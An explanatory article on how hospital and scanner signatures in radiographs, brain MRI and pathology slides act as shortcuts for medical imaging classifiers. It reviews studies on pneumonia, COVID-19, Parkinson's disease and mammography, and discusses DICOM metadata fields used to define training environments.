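# Hospital and scanner identity in medical imaging AI, as a shortcut and as an environment label

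## What hospitals and scanners leave in a medical image

Medical imaging AI consists largely of classifiers, programs that take a radiograph, a brain scan or a digitised tissue slide and return a score for some diagnosis. Developers fit a classifier to thousands of past images with known diagnoses. Most use neural networks, which learn during fitting which pixel patterns count towards the score, rather than having a programmer choose them.

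Some of those patterns have nothing to do with disease. An image also carries traces of its *site*, the place it came from, usually a hospital or study centre. Any pattern that reveals the site or the scanner is a *site signature*. Hospitals also keep much of this information as *acquisition metadata*, the hospital, scanner model, software version and protocol recorded for each image. When one hospital sees more disease than another, a network can raise its score by recognising the hospital. Researchers use the recorded hospital and scanner to detect this problem and correct for it.

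### How the traces get in

A chest radiograph's appearance depends on how the manufacturer built the detector, how the technician set the exposure and positioned the patient, how software converted the detector's readings into a greyscale image, and how the archive compressed the file. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reports that the large public collections of chest radiographs differ systematically in detectors, exposure, positioning and preprocessing. Each collection's curators also shrank the images and adjusted their contrast in their own way before release, which added further differences.

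Other traces are visible. Technicians place a small metal letter, called a laterality marker, in the field of view to show which side of the patient is left or right, and the style of the letter varies between hospitals. Some machines burn text into the image, such as the word PORTABLE on a bedside radiograph. Traces can also differ within one hospital. When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) looked through images by hand for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they found that one department's radiographs were archived with inverted greys, so that air appeared white.

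Sites that collect brain MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scans differ in scanner make, magnetic field strength, scan settings and image reconstruction software.

Pathology images go through the longest series of steps, which Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trace from tissue to file in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. The laboratory either freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin, and each method leaves its own artefacts. Staff then stain the slice with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and the colour depends on the recipe and on how long each dye stays on. Finally, a slide scanner photographs the glass with its own calibration, resolution and magnification, and compression can leave further marks. In sample images of matching tissue classes in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation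 Models* (2026), one centre's tiles are markedly more purple than another's. Even slides stained under the same protocol can look different from one scanner to the next, according to *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026). In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) call it scanner bias when a model's output for the same piece of tissue varies with the machine that scanned it.

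### Recovering the site from the pixels

The direct way to measure a site signature is to train a network to identify the source of an image. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, did this with four public collections of chest radiographs, three from the United States and one from Spain. They took 100,000 images from each, gave them all the same file format, compression and size, cropped them to the lungs, and put black patches over the upper corners, where most markers sit. Their best network identified the source of 99.28% of images, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 98.96% when they blanked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the adjoining vessels, and still about 88.6% on outline drawings of the organs with no greys.

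Those figures probably overstate what the hospitals alone contribute. Each collection was processed separately before release, and converting them all to a common file format does not undo that processing. The outline result also suggests that body build, posture or the software that traced the organs accounts for part of the signature. Still, the experiment shows that covering the markers does not hide the source.

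Many newer systems start from a *foundation model*, a large model pretrained on many images that others reuse to extract features. In pathology, such a model turns a small square of a slide into a list of several hundred numbers or more, its features, and a much smaller classifier predicts the cancer type from them. Researchers check what the features contain with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the features while the large model stays frozen. They can train one probe to predict the cancer type, which tests for biology, and another to predict the hospital, which tests for the site signature. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, ran both on ten pathology foundation models, with tissue from five centres and five cancer types. For one of the models, Phikon-v2, the probes predicted the centre correctly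 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) found that a network's features can reveal the site of a brain MRI scan without any pretraining. On scans from six centres, features from an untrained network with random weights revealed the site as well as those from two pretrained networks did. Rahbar then dropped the network and shrank each scan to a block of 12 × 12 × 12 values. A simple classifier predicted the site from those 1,728 numbers with a score of 0.95, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.33 for the patient's sex. The 0.95 comes from a single division of 331 people into training and test groups, so the second decimal means little. But the main finding, site scores near 0.9 with or without pretraining, held up on a second cohort from entirely different centres.

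The available checks suggest that recorded differences between hospitals' patients explain only a little of these classifiers' ability to identify a site. Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features, and site prediction kept at least 95% of its value. Howard and colleagues made a similar comparison on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour slides from many hospitals. They reported it as an *AUC*, which here is the probability that a model scores a random slide from one hospital above a random slide from the others; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a diagnosis, AUC compares diseased and healthy cases in the same way. A network identifying the hospital from the slides reached an AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer, while prediction from the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623. Unrecorded differences between patients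 could still contribute; Rahbar mentions head movement during the scan.

### Three routes from site to diagnosis

A readable site signature can distort a diagnosis only if the site is also correlated with the label, which can happen in two ways. These two and the site's effect on the pixels make three routes, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) provides terms to distinguish them.

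First, sites use different scanners or protocols, so the same anatomy produces different images. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift.

A hospital's images also reflect its *case mix*, the kinds of patients it sees, including how common and how severe the disease is. MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from one Boston hospital, over-represents critically ill patients from intensive care. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, tumour stage varied between the submitting hospitals for all six cancers that Howard and colleagues examined. Castro and colleagues use "prevalence shift" for a change in the share of diseased cases and "population shift" for differences in the patients' age, sex, habits or ancestry.

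Third, hospitals may label images differently. Two centres may use slightly different grading scales, or one may rely on trainees and the other on senior radiologists, so the same image would get a different label at each (annotation shift). In large radiograph collections, differences also come from the software that extracted most of the labels from written reports. Rafferty and Rajan note that CheXpert keeps "uncertain" as a separate category, while ChestX-ray14 often counts it as yes or no. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore report different rates of pneumonia.

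The second and third routes can look the same in the data. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post on the pneumonia work, gives the example of a scanner whose images carry more pneumonia labels than others. Sicker patients may pass through it, which would be a prevalence shift, or the radiologist who reads its images may be quicker to suspect pneumonia, which would be an annotation shift. The two need different remedies. If researchers know the true rate of disease at the hospital where they want to use a model, they can correct for a prevalence shift by reweighting the training cases. For annotation shift, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution short of recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the images again.

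A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, and that may stop predicting the label elsewhere. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a simple case in which a hospital keeps one X-ray machine in a dedicated COVID-19 ward, so the machine's signature identifies the class. Site can work as a shortcut only when the first route combines with the second or the third, so that the pixels carry information about the site and the case mix or the labelling links the site to the label.

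An invented example shows how much hospital identity alone can help a classifier. Suppose hospital A takes radiographs of 1,000 inpatients, 400 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B takes radiographs of 1,000 outpatients, 100 of them with pneumonia. A classifier ignores the lungs and gives every image from A the same score and every image from B a single lower score. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. The ill patient comes from A with probability 400/500 = 0.8 and the healthy one comes from B with probability 900/1,500 = 0.6, so the classifier ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Both come from the same hospital, and so tie, with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. The AUC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70.

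If each hospital has 250 cases of pneumonia instead, the same calculation gives 0.5. The signature is as easy to detect as before, but knowing the hospital no longer helps to rank the patients. Zech and colleagues saw the same effect in real radiographs. When they equalised the pneumonia rates of two hospital systems, the gap between results at those hospitals and results elsewhere nearly closed.

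### One column, two uses

The researcher who assembles the 2,000 radiographs also has a spreadsheet listing the hospital each one came from. The hospital alone predicts the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.70, so a model can exploit it as a shortcut. The researcher can also use the hospital labels to check which patterns hold in both hospitals.

In the second use, the column divides the images into *environments*. Each environment is a group of images that the researcher treats as coming from one set of conditions, and the model should behave the same across all of them. Here the radiographs from A are one environment and those from B another. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the word in this sense, with scanners, protocols and patient populations as typical differences between environments. Within hospital A, the images of ill and healthy patients all have A's signature,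 so the signature cannot separate the two groups. A white patch in the lower lung may well separate them, and if it also does so in B, it is a much better candidate for a sign of pneumonia than A's style of metal marker.

The comparison requires both ill and healthy patients at each hospital, a condition known as overlap. If every case of pneumonia came from A, there would be nothing to compare. Even with overlap, a pattern can hold at both hospitals without being a sign of disease. Clinicians order bedside radiographs for patients too sick to leave their beds, so marks of a portable machine may be associated with pneumonia at A, B and most other hospitals.

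*Harmonisation*, which adjusts measurements or images to remove differences caused by equipment while keeping biological ones, depends on the same column. If A's MRI scanner makes the cortex look 0.1 mm thicker than B's does in comparable people, harmonisation subtracts 0.1 mm from A's measurements. But the patients at A and B may not be comparable. If A's patients really do have a thicker cortex on average, a correction that simply equalises the two averages removes that difference along with the scanner effect.

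Deleting the hospital or scanner column from a dataset does not remove the shortcut, and it leaves researchers without the means to find it. An image classifier usually never receives that column, and the experiments with chest radiographs and brain scans show that the pixels are enough to recover the site. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, argue that researchers should routinely report metadata on patients, hospitals and processing, partly because a model can explicitly control for a confounder only if someone has recorded it.

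### Testing inside and outside the training hospitals

Developers estimate how well a model will do on new patients by testing it on images held back from training. These images come from the same hospitals as the training images in an *internal test*, and from other hospitals in an *external test*. A model that recognises hospitals A and B will do well on unseen patients from A and B, because the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differ among those patients too. Recognising A and B doesn't help it tell ill patients from healthy ones at a third hospital, C.

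Rafferty and Rajan measured the difference between the two kinds of test with seven network designs and four chest X-ray collections. One network trained on the Spanish collection PadChest averaged an AUC of 0.944 over six categories on new PadChest images, but 0.814, 0.646 and 0.578 on the three American collections. The last score is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A drop like that need not come from a shortcut. The labelling software and the patients also differ between some of these collections. Luu and Tuchinov (2026) give another reason for caution in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI*. They trained probes on features from 17 public datasets to recognise the type of MRI sequence, the scan setting that determines which tissues look bright. The probes worked within each dataset, but for most of the models they failed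 on a dataset left out of training. In most of the models, the difference between one sequence and another took a different direction in the feature space for each dataset. The features also encoded the dataset itself, but this did not cause the failure, and four methods of removing that signal never improved transfer to the left-out dataset.

A good result on an external test can also be misleading. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If either is correlated with the diagnosis at both the new and original hospitals, a classifier that relies on it will pass the external test.

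## Cases in which classifiers used the hospital or scanner

A classifier's features can reveal the hospital even if the classifier doesn't use the hospital to make its diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) discuss the same problem for race and sex in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They write that a model may encode such a characteristic, but that it remains unclear how to establish that the model uses it.

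Rafferty and Rajan trained a network that could tell their four chest X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. Their disease classifiers could therefore have used an image's source, but this result doesn't show that they did.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) compares how easily patient attributes can be read from the models' features with how much they contribute to the prediction of radiographic findings. Of 24 attributes, sex was the easiest to read, with an AUC of 0.942, but it contributed almost nothing to the predictions, with an average attributable drop in AUC below 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but contributed more. The method measures only linear use, so it could miss more complicated kinds.

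Researchers get better evidence that a classifier relies on the hospital or scanner when they change the training data or the image and observe the effect. Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital correlated with pneumonia in the training data, and DeGrave and colleagues edited a mark in the image in their COVID-19 study. Studies of Parkinson's disease and mammography show just as clearly that models can identify the source from the image, but they give weaker evidence that classifiers rely on it.

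### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. They obtained 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The share of images labeled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

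Case mix probably explains part of that difference, since most of the Mount Sinai images were bedside radiographs of inpatients, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. Labelling probably explains another part. The software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two systems used. The study couldn't determine how much each factor contributed.

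Zech and colleagues trained the same network design on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and measured the AUCs for pneumonia. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai images by patient, so that no patient had images in both the training and test sets. They used the Indiana images only for the external test.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
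|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana, so the pooled internal test alone would have greatly overstated its performance at Indiana. The gap looks larger when the threshold is set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in each test, as a screening programme might do. At that setting, the network correctly cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free images in the pooled set, but only 23% at Indiana.

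The jointly trained network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained on a single hospital. Joint training had barely changed how well the network separated ill from healthy patients in the same hospital, and the high score appeared only when the test mixed the two hospitals.

Pooling the training data did not visibly reduce performance at Indiana, where the jointly trained network scored highest of the three, at 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). But the ranking is uncertain because the interval is wide and the Indiana set contains only 39 images with pneumonia.

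Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. They also divided each image in a sample from NIH into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The metal laterality markers had a particularly strong influence on the network's predictions, but it could identify the hospital without them.

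### The AUC of a classifier that knows only the hospital

In response to reviewers' comments, Zech and colleagues built a trivial model for comparison, which ignored the images and ranked each case by its hospital's pneumonia rate. This model reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test set.

The pneumonia rates and the sizes of the test sets explain most of that number. If a classifier calls every Mount Sinai image positive and every NIH image negative, its true positive rate *t* is the share of all pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and its false positive rate *f* is the share of all pneumonia-free images that come from Mount Sinai.

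As in the example of hospitals A and B, the AUC is the probability of a correct ranking plus half the probability of a tie:

AUC = *t*(1 − *f*) + ½[*tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*)] = (1 + *t* − *f*)/2.

The test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the overall pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images would show pneumonia, so *t* is 2,869/3,134, or 0.915. That leaves about 5,519 and 21,797 images without pneumonia, so *f* is 5,519/27,316, or 0.202. The formula then gives an AUC of 0.857. This is slightly below 0.861 because the Mount Sinai test images had a slightly higher pneumonia rate than the full collection, about 36% judging by the accuracy figures in the study.

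The same quantities help to explain the pooled AUC of 0.931. In about 73% of the possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. In about 2% the reverse is true, and in the other 25% both patients come from the same hospital. A model that always scored Mount Sinai images above NIH images, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as the real network did, would have a pooled AUC of 0.731 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733, or about 0.93. The network's result is therefore what one would expect if it sorted images almost completely by hospital and had a moderate ability to recognise pneumonia within each one.

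That calculation doesn't show what caused the sorting. Mount Sinai's patients had more visible signs of other illnesses. For example, the labels record fluid around the lungs in 46.1% of its images and 11.9% of NIH's. The network trained on Mount Sinai alone could not have learned that NIH had less pneumonia, yet its AUC on the pooled test was 0.862, higher than at either hospital separately. It must have given Mount Sinai images higher scores on average, and sicker-looking patients could be the reason. A pooled AUC well above the AUCs of the individual hospitals is a good warning sign, but it isn't enough to tell whether a network uses the site signature.

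### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

Zech and colleagues then ran an experiment that comes much closer to settling the question. They drew five cohorts from the NIH and Mount Sinai data, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, but the cohorts differed in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on new patients with cases divided the same way and on the Indiana images.

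In this table, the hospital-only AUC follows from the formula above, and the other AUCs are the study's measurements.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
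| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and Indiana AUCs were nearly the same. As the rates moved apart, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell.

This is causal evidence because the researchers set the link between hospital and pneumonia themselves, while keeping the hospitals, the number of patients from each and the overall pneumonia rate the same. The hospital signatures were presumably just as detectable in every cohort. In the last two rows, the researchers gave NIH the higher pneumonia rate, the reverse of the real situation, and the internal AUC still rose, so it is also hard to attribute the gain to sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai.

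The evidence that this reliance harms patients at other hospitals is less firm. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, and the confidence intervals there for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the most skewed network (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The skewed cohorts also took nearly all their pneumonia cases from a single hospital, which gave the network less variety to learn from and could have lowered its external score even without a shortcut. The shortcut probably caused at least part of the fall at Indiana, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

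Researchers can also equalise the groups in the test data instead of the training data, as in a study of hip fractures discussed later.

### Two departments with different machines

Radiographs can differ between departments of the same hospital. For 31,076 of Mount Sinai's bedside radiographs, the records showed whether the patient was on an inpatient ward or in the emergency department. A network trained to distinguish the two correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in its test set. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

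Zech and colleagues worked out the reason only afterwards. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The Fujifilm images were the ones in the archive with inverted greys, and they also carried distinctive text showing the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner.

This result shows that the department could be identified from the images. The study did not test whether the pneumonia classifier used the department, but doing so would have helped little. About 93% of the images came from the wards, so the formula gives an AUC of only about 0.51 for a classifier that uses only the department. The gain could be much larger in a hospital that used one machine for intensive care and another for outpatients. Researchers could not detect this shortcut if the dataset recorded only the hospital's name.

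### COVID-19 radiographs from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few radiographs of patients with COVID-19, so many took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. The University of Washington's Allen School of computer science quotes Joseph Janizek as calling this "worst-case confounding". In the formula above, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0, so a classifier that recognises only the source has a perfect AUC.

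DeGrave and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) recreated this situation in two datasets. The first took its positives from an online repository of 408 radiographs, which its curators had gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negatives from ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection. The second used more similar sources. Its positives came from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, and its negatives came from PadChest, a collection from one hospital in the same region. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

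The networks reached internal AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 but external AUCs of only 0.76 and 0.70, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts because its images came from one region, but networks trained on it had a similar drop.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. Simpler models showed the same gap, including one that fitted only a logistic regression to features from a pretrained network. The two sets of images also defined positive cases differently, since images in scientific papers were more likely to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels relied on laboratory tests. The gap remained after the researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that a positive required a radiologist's note of COVID-19. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect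 COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that the choice of architecture had limited impact, whereas changing the data had a sizeable one.

A drop in performance on external data suggests a shortcut but doesn't identify it. To look for the cues, the researchers used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

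The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative images into convincing positives and vice versa. These networks darkened or lightened the lungs, as they should if COVID-19 was visible in them, but they also added and removed markers and changed the brightness along the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis. Because the lungs and the irrelevant details changed together, this test can't separate their effects.

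Editing one detail of an image at a time can show whether a classifier uses that detail. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a COVID-19-positive and a negative radiograph. The network gave the negative image odds of COVID-19 of about one in a million with its original marker and about even odds with the marker from the positive image. The positive image's odds fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1, so the network still classified it as positive. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None changed the positive image's score more than the marker swap did, and only four did so for the negative image.

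Shoulder position had a similar effect. In the training data, the shoulders tended to sit at the upper border of COVID-positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120.

These edits show directly that the diagnosis depended on details that differed between the sources. They were made to only a few images, so they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis in practice. "Source" is also broader here than "hospital", because the arrows and cropping in the online repository came from journals and websites and would not normally appear in a hospital's own images.

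Patient positioning could still work as a shortcut in the external test, because it differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets. Part of the external AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore be unrelated to COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the external performance came from positioning.

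A cue can also be detectable in two datasets but have opposite associations with the disease. In the Spanish dataset, the beam passed from front to back in 58.1% of the images in the positive collection and 4.7% in the negative one. In the other dataset, the figures were 26% in the repository that supplied the positives and 40% in ChestX-ray14. A network that linked beam direction to COVID-19 in one dataset would have made more mistakes in the other.

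The shortcuts in a collection seem to depend on how the curators assembled it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative images, the shortcut is available to any model trained on them. The classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists assembled. They detected neither in three collections that medical professionals curated, although other cues, such as markers, could still be present. Because the classifiers test the data, they show which shortcuts a diagnostic model could use but not whether it uses them.

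### Parkinson's disease across 41 sites

Brain scans are a harder case, because they rarely contain anything as obvious as a metal letter that a researcher can swap. In the subtitle of *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues ask whether the disease classifier is "a secret site classifier". They used 1,880 MRI scans from 867 people with Parkinson's disease and 1,013 healthy people, taken at 41 sites on 19 scanner models. In an earlier study of the same scans, *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (2023), Souza, Wilms and colleagues had trained models to identify the site directly, which tests only whether the site can be identified from a scan. The later study examined what information a network contains after it has been trained to diagnose the disease.

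A Parkinson's network classified 74% of the test scans correctly. Probes trained on the frozen features that feed its last layer correctly identified the site for 71% of scans, the scanner for 79% and the person's sex for 75%.

The figures for site and scanner are striking given that there were 41 possible sites and 19 possible scanners, though the number of scans per site varied a lot and the probe recognised only about 20 of the sites. The figure for sex is less impressive than it appears, because about 65% of the people in the test set were men and always answering "male" would have been right on about 65% of scans. The probe correctly identified 92% of the men and 45% of the women.

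Site and scanner were also informative about the diagnosis. One contributing collection, OASIS, included only healthy people, and others recruited patients at particular stages of the disease. Sex was not informative, because about the same proportion of men and women had Parkinson's disease.

Souza and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether the network relied on site or scanner. The analysis estimates how much of the association between a person's true diagnosis and the network's diagnosis runs through a third variable, here the site or scanner predicted by the probe. For site, the indirect effect was 1.499 and the direct effect 1.490, so about half of the association ran through the predicted site. For scanner, the indirect effect was 0.728 and the direct effect 2.003. The researchers conclude that the network may act partly as a hidden site classifier.

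The problem with that inference is that the probe and the diagnostic layer read the same features, and the sites had different proportions of patients. Even if a network's features contained only genuine signs of Parkinson's disease, a probe for site would learn to assign scans with those signs to the sites with higher proportions of patients. If the network misclassified a healthy person as a patient, the probe would tend to wrongly assign the scan to one of those sites too. The analysis could then find an indirect effect even though the network had used no site signature.

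Signs of one disease could hardly distinguish about 20 sites, so the network's features almost certainly contain site information. We don't yet know whether the diagnosis depends on it. Souza and colleagues did not equalise disease rates across sites, edit the scans or test on a site left out of training. Every site contributed to both the training and test sets, so the 74% accuracy would include any benefit from recognising the site.

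### Mammograms from three collections

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) starts from the shortage of positive examples in breast screening datasets, which arises because few women who attend screening have a suspicious finding. Developers might hope to improve a model by adding positive cases from other collections.

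The researchers started with 5,997 exams from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. They added abnormal cases from CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitised film mammograms, and from CMMD, a Chinese collection of digital mammograms. Neither collection contains normal screening exams, so every image they added was positive. The researchers processed all three collections in the same way, then trained a single linear layer on the frozen features of a network pretrained on mammograms.

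The added cases made the model worse on a fixed test set from the Canadian programme. The AUC was 0.737 with only Canadian training data, and fell to 0.644 with the CMMD cases added, 0.640 with the CBIS-DDSM cases and 0.620 with both. At one fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images that the model detected fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

The researchers then used the same frozen features to predict which collection an image came from, with an average AUC of 0.9998. The shared processing had therefore removed almost none of the signature. The researchers suggest that the added positives made the model more likely to detect the image's source instead of the abnormality.

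The study's own results give some reason to doubt this. In a further test, the negatives were all Canadian, while the positives came from both Canada and the added collections. A model that gave high scores to non-Canadian images would do well on this test. If the test sets followed the study's 20% split, CMMD images would outnumber the Canadian positives by about six to one, and such a model would score above 0.9. The study's models scored between 0.648 and 0.653. It is unclear why they didn't score higher, since the source was easy to read from the features.

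The drop has other possible explanations that don't require the model to recognise the source. The added collections contain mostly clear cancers, whereas screening findings are often subtle. Each training batch of 80 images also included 20 positives, all of them Canadian before the addition. With CMMD in the training set, about three or fewer would have been Canadian if the procedure sampled positives at random. The model may therefore have seen too few examples of the kind of findings it had to detect.

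Making the disease rate equal across sources, as Zech and colleagues did, would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can't do this with these collections because two of the three have no normal exams.

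## Choosing the metadata that define an imaging environment

At Mount Sinai, the department separated the Konica Minolta images from the Fujifilm ones, which the hospital's name would not have done. Researchers can usually define environments by any of several metadata fields, from the country to the settings of a single scan. Narrower labels make the images in each environment more alike but leave fewer patients in each, and sometimes those patients all have the same diagnosis.

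### The header of a radiology image

Most radiology equipment saves images in the DICOM format (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a standard that the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) publishes. A DICOM file contains the pixels and a header with fields that describe the patient, the examination and the equipment. Each field has a name and a numerical tag. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024) defines most of the fields in this table.

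| Label | Where to find it | Differences it separates | Differences it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or dataset | The source of the files | Populations, curators' processing | Hospitals and all their equipment |
| Hospital | Institution Name (0008,0080) | Case mix, labelling habits | Machines and protocols within the hospital |
| Department | Institutional Department Name (0008,1040) | Ward, emergency and outpatient equipment | Machines within the department |
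| Manufacturer | Manufacturer (0008,0070) | Detector design, image processing | Models, settings, hospitals |
| Scanner model | Manufacturer's Model Name (0008,1090) | Hardware generations | Software, settings, hospitals |
| Individual device | Device Serial Number (0018,1000) | Calibration and wear of one machine | Changes to that machine over time |
| Software version | Software Versions (0018,1020) | Processing before and after an upgrade | Settings for different examinations |
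| Protocol and reconstruction | Protocol Name (0018,1030) and settings such as slice thickness (0018,0050) | Contrast, resolution, noise | Hospitals that use the same settings |

The institution and department fields record where the scanner is located. If a clinic sends a patient to a larger hospital for a scan, the header lists the larger hospital.

The standard makes most of these fields optional. The manufacturer field must be present but can be empty, and a file can leave out the other equipment fields. Some image types use an enhanced set of equipment fields, and for these NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022) requires a manufacturer, model, serial number and software version.

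Even a correct serial number may identify only part of the equipment. NEMA notes that it can belong to the reader that scans an X-ray plate, in which case it doesn't identify the plate or the X-ray generator.

### How much the labels differ in practice

A hospital label combines several of the differences that Castro and colleagues separate. Besides acquisition and annotation shift, they describe manifestation shift, in which the same disease changes the anatomy differently in two populations. A hospital label is useful when researchers suspect that annotation habits differ, because the equipment fields don't record who interpreted the images. It is less useful for finding the technical cause of a difference.

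One hospital can also have many scanners. In *AutoComBat*, Carré, Battistella and colleagues (2022) examined brain MRI scans of 232 people with tumours. For one type of scan, the 98 patients from Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit were imaged on at least seven scanner models in total.

Manufacturer is a coarser label than model, but it may cover much of the technical difference. *DSMRI* describes a study by Tian and colleagues in which the same volunteers had brain scans at several sites, so differences between patients could not explain the results. Manufacturer had the largest effect on grey matter measurements, followed by scanner model. For photographs of the retina, *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2020) found that a classifier trained on one brand of camera did worse on four others. The brands differed in sharpness, and sharp edges help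 distinguish a sign of diabetic eye disease from harmless-looking deposits. Clinics with different cameras may also have had different patients, so the camera may not account for the whole drop.

Two machines of the same model can run on very different settings, but a label based on scanner model would treat them as one source. In Carré and colleagues' data, Henry Ford and St Joseph Hospital in Phoenix both used the GE Signa Excite. The repetition time, which is the interval between the scanner's radio pulses, strongly affects the contrast between tissues. For scans taken after an injection of contrast agent, it averaged 2,989 milliseconds at Henry Ford and 45 milliseconds at St Joseph.

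Protocol labels would separate them, but the protocol can depend on how ill the patient is. *The Protocol Genome A Self Supervised Learning Framework from DICOM Headers* (2025) gives the example of doctors ordering contrast-enhanced scans for sicker patients, though it doesn't measure how often this happens. If the practice is common, environments defined by protocol may lack overlap, with too few healthy patients in some and too few ill ones in others.

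### Missing and wrong entries

Most published audits of image metadata concern the body part shown. In *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization* (2002), Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues checked the headers from two CT and two MRI scanners at Aachen University Hospital. Only one of the four scanners filled in the Body Part Examined field, and 90 of 580 images (15.5%) had a wrong entry. A year later, 15.3% of 562 images had a wrong entry.

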